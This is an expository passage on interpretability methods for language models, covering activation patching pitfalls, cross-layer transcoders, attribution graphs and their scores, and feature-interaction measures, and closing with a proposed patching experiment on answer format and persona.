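Patching a single direction can also mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Let u be a direction in which two prompts differ but which later layers ignore, and w a perpendicular direction that later layers use but in which the prompts don't differ. Suppose the first prompt's activation is u and the second's is −u. Patching the second prompt along v = (u + w)/√2 raises its component along v from −1/√2 to 1/√2. This adds u + w to −u, leaving w, so the output changes although neither prompt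 contained any w. Replacing the whole vector avoids this problem, but then one can't tell which part mattered. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also depend on how one corrupts the prompt and measures the output.

Patching can still distinguish separate from joint representation if the two predict different outputs. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues (2024) tested this for concepts and languages by averaging a concept's vectors over prompts in several languages and inserting the average into a prompt that asked for a different concept in Chinese. If the model represented each concept jointly with its language, the languages should interfere with each other and make the translation worse. Instead, for patches at layers 0 to 15, the model gave the inserted concept in Chinese with very high probability.

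The patch stopped working after layer 15 because the last token no longer read from the concept's token. So the layer where a patch stops working may show when information moved to another token rather than when its representation changed.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Patching tests one hypothesis at a time. Researchers can find hypotheses to test by building a simplified copy of the model and tracing its computation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't provide this copy, because it describes a vector without showing how the model computed it. Researchers can instead use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that this adds a new kind of error, in which the transcoder predicts the right output by a different mechanism from the model's.

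Cross-layer transcoders, the strictly causal kind of crosscoder, predict the MLP outputs of all layers together. If aₗ is the list of activations at layer l, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

ŷₘ = D₁→ₘ a₁ + D₂→ₘ a₂ + … + Dₘ→ₘ aₘ,

where each D is a separate decoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They had left out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

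To explain a particular prompt, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from earlier ones, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. They also add a fixed error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. The copy then reproduces every vector on that prompt exactly, but only because they built it to do so.

### Attribution graphs

With these parts frozen, each latent's input is a sum of contributions. Suppose the multiple-choice addition latent gets 2 from the addition latent, 1.5 from the format latent and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 3. An attribution graph runs from the prompt's tokens to the output and shows these contributions as arrows.

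The arrows are the same whether the merge works as an AND or an OR. If the latent's threshold is 2.5, removing either parent switches it off, so the merge is an AND. If the threshold is 0.5, either parent is enough to keep it on, so the merge is an OR.

For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found good evidence that these paths are partly separate by reversing the sign of groups of latents in the model itself. Doing this to the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the other path intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

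Attribution graphs work much less well for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires on tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model makes that choice through its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. They also found three latents that seem to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these affect its answer. Still, an attribution graph could miss the step at which a model combines 17 + 26 with the order of the options.

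### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error terms account for. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, weighted toward influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

For a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths can explain such a gap. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or tokens, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

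So the replacement score is higher for graphs with short paths, whether or not the model's computation follows them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness with open-source transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These high scores show that errors play a small role in the graphs, but not that the model computes in the same steps.

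A better test is to intervene on both the copy and the model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect. They also made the same changes to the copy and to the model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring layers than for long chains.

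Some of these tests are easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, adding a latent's contribution to the residual stream almost inevitably affects a later latent that reads in that direction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the indirect effects as the real test. If A activates B and B activates C in the graph, suppressing A should lower C. Removing a single latent can also be uninformative. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most cross-layer transcoder latents had no measurable effect when removed alone.

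### How a transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps even when they make no errors. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong and as an ICML paper, argue that the training objective encourages this. They built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its mechanism exactly. It computes

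(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1 and the other two are 0, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If c changes to −1, g falls to 0 and so does i. The second layer therefore combines two results from the first.

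Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Four more handled cases where one of the XORs is false. The transcoder suggests that the network looks up the answer in one step, but removing the network's second-layer neuron would destroy the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

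The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors, an option Lindsey and colleagues rejected for crosscoders. In the example, one latent could write e and g at the first layer and another could write i at the second, and their lengths would add up to √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41. A single latent that writes all three has a length of √3 ≈ 1.73. The actual penalty also levels off for large values, so additional decoder vectors add even less to it.

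Adding up the lengths for each layer separately would make the two descriptions equally long. This would remove the shortcut's advantage without giving a reason to prefer the accurate description. One commenter on the post tried such a penalty on Qwen3 and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers.

Like a crosscoder, a transcoder could make content and context seem to meet too early. If the model recognises addition and the multiple-choice format at layer 9 and combines them at layer 12, the transcoder could have a layer 9 latent for multiple-choice addition that writes straight to layer 12. This is most likely when there are few combinations, such as a handful of tasks in three formats. A full lookup table for the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would need far more latents. Haiku's transcoder did have intermediate latents for arithmetic, such as one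 for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

### Does this happen in language models?

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones. Separate transcoders trained together under the same conditions had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs from separate transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

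They also examined how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows a list of other verbs. Separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents, and its graph made the completion look like pure memorisation.

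Commenters objected that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so Lange and colleagues should test the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. For a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 3 and i = 2, and a lookup table learned from the 16 original inputs may well give something else. Lange and colleagues liked the test but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ. I think they are right when the study is about where features combine, because the location of that step is what the study is trying to find.

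The other objection was that the licence example might just be one missing latent. Lange and colleagues answered that the objective rewards leaving out such latents, but acknowledged that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism here. Gemma may really have memorised the licence. The toy network proves that the shortcut is possible, and the results from GPT-2 and Gemma make it plausible in real models but don't show how common it is.

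Transcoders for a single layer can also find the wrong mechanism. Olah trained one on a layer that computes the absolute value of each value in its input separately. When one particular input, with its first three values equal to 1, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent for that whole input. Using this latent was sparser than using three, but the layer processes that input the same way as any other.

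In the real layer, a small change to the first value affects only the first output, but with the memorised latent it affects all three. A layer's responses to small input changes form a matrix called the Jacobian. Olah removed most of the memorisation by also training the transcoder to match this matrix.

### Latents that are nearly neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used the Jacobian to examine which latents reflect the model's computation in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many latents were close copies of single MLP neurons, with input and output directions that each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. In late layers, these latents accounted for around half of all latent activations.

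At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP block's Jacobian. The neuron-like latents alone matched this similarity, while the other latents reached only about 0.05. Most latents that reappeared with a different random seed were also neuron-like. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neuron-like latents for arithmetic lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

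This is a reason to doubt that a merged latent corresponds to a step in the MLP's computation if it doesn't resemble any neuron, even if it describes the vectors well. But the Jacobian only measures responses to small changes, and some useful latents combine several neurons. For example, Gemma activates three neurons for the colour red that each respond to other things too, and transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons isolate the colour.

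Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, in two cross-layer transcoders, that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They call this result preliminary, but it fits the argument that the connections to later layers may not reflect the model's own steps.

### Effects that don't add up

If a model combines two features, the effect of both together should differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), and the features for addition and the multiple-choice format each contribute 0.8 to x. The neuron outputs 0 when either feature is active alone, but 0.6 when both are active.

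*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of such interactions from compact proofs, which use an understanding of a network to prove how well it performs with less calculation than running it on every input. A proof that treats crosscoder latents as independent has an error wherever several of them affect the same neuron. At each neuron, the measure takes the latent with the largest contribution as dominant. Any other latent's interaction with it is, up to a constant,

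(length of the neuron's output weights) × |the other latent's contribution to the neuron's input|.

In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the dominant latent made up 30% of the total contribution on average. Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron of a middle layer retained 10% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 63%. Most of the performance that an ordinary crosscoder recovers at these neurons therefore depends on several latents at once.

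However, the measure doesn't show that a neuron's inputs interact in its output. If the neuron computed ReLU(x) instead, its output would be just the sum of the two contributions, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, but the measure would be the same.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) instead measure interactions in the model's output. For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest latents at one layer, remove many different subsets of them, and record how the output changes. They then fit these changes as a sum of the latents' separate effects. The additivity residual is the share of variance that this fit leaves unexplained.

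For two latents, let g be the output with a given set of them left in. The interaction is

g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

The interaction is 1 if the output is 1 only when both inputs are present (an AND), and −1 if either input is enough (an OR). The additivity residual is 1/3 in both cases, so only the sign of the interaction distinguishes them.

The residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was 0.02, compared with 0.12 when Ma and colleagues divided the same activity along random directions. Steering produced much larger interactions. When they added combinations of 16 directions to Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice exam, the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. It would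 therefore be risky to predict the result of steering with both a persona and a format from their separate effects.

The residual usually fell with depth, but it also fell for random directions, probably because fewer layers remained in which effects could interact. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the model had already combined the features. A study that looks for the layer where a model combines content and context needs the same comparison with random directions.

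### A test for format and persona

A patching experiment could test the running example more directly. The prompt would be the question "What is 17 + 26?" with the options A) 33, B) 43, C) 44 and D) 53, followed by either "Reply with the letter" or "Reply with the number". The correct replies are B and 43. Because the instruction comes last, the tokens before it have identical vectors in both versions, so the requested format can only affect the vectors from the instruction onwards.

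Let h(q, letter) and h(q, number) be the last token's vectors at some layer. Calculate the average difference between the two versions for many other questions, with the correct letters evenly balanced, and call it δ. Then

h(q, number) + δ

estimates what the vector for the letter version would be if content and format were simply side by side. It lacks anything specific to this question in this format. Two patches use this idea:

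| Patch at the last token | If side by side | If joint |
|---|---|---|
| Letter version: replace the vector with the estimate | B | A letter, but B no more often than chance |
| Number version: add the letter-minus-number difference from one other question, whose answer is A | B | A, or a mixture of answers |

If the second patch leaves the answer at 43, the result for that layer is uninformative, because the format may not have reached the last token yet or later layers may have read the instruction again.

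Repeating both patches at every layer would give a curve of their effects by layer. If the model combines format and content at layer 18, the first patch should leave B intact up to layer 17 and start to disrupt it at layer 18 or later. The disruption could come late because later layers can restore the missing information from other tokens. Patching several consecutive layers at once would make this recovery harder.

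The same design works for personas if the final instruction sets the persona and every reply starts with "The answer is". A pirate should still answer 43, so removing the joint part should not change the number at any layer. A pupil who always forgets to carry should answer 33, which requires the model to combine the persona with the sum. For the pupil, the estimate should still give 33 before the model combines the two, but not reliably afterwards. This only works if the model plays the pupil consistently without any patch.

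Several controls are necessary:

- Insert the complete letter vector for the same question into the number version. If this never produces B, patching the last token at that layer can't test either hypothesis.
- Change the letter vector by an equally large amount in a random direction. If B disappears just as often, the patch is merely damaging the model.
- Calculate δ from two wordings of the letter instruction. Adding it should leave the answer unchanged.
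- Repeat the test with other questions and wordings, and measure both the answers and their probabilities.

Side-by-side representation at a layer is refuted if replacing the vector with the estimate reduces B to chance while the random change doesn't, or if the model gives the other question's answer, A. The claim that the model relies on a joint representation at that layer is refuted if the model still answers B after both patches, even over several layers, and the complete letter vector produces B.

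If the merge itself is part of the mechanism, removing the merged latent at the layer where the joint part starts to matter should disrupt the answer in the same way as removing the joint part. For an AND merge, blocking either parent's contribution to the next layer should also switch the merged latent off. If the answer stays B without the merged latent, and no other latent has taken over its role, the correspondence may be real, but the model doesn't use it to choose the answer.
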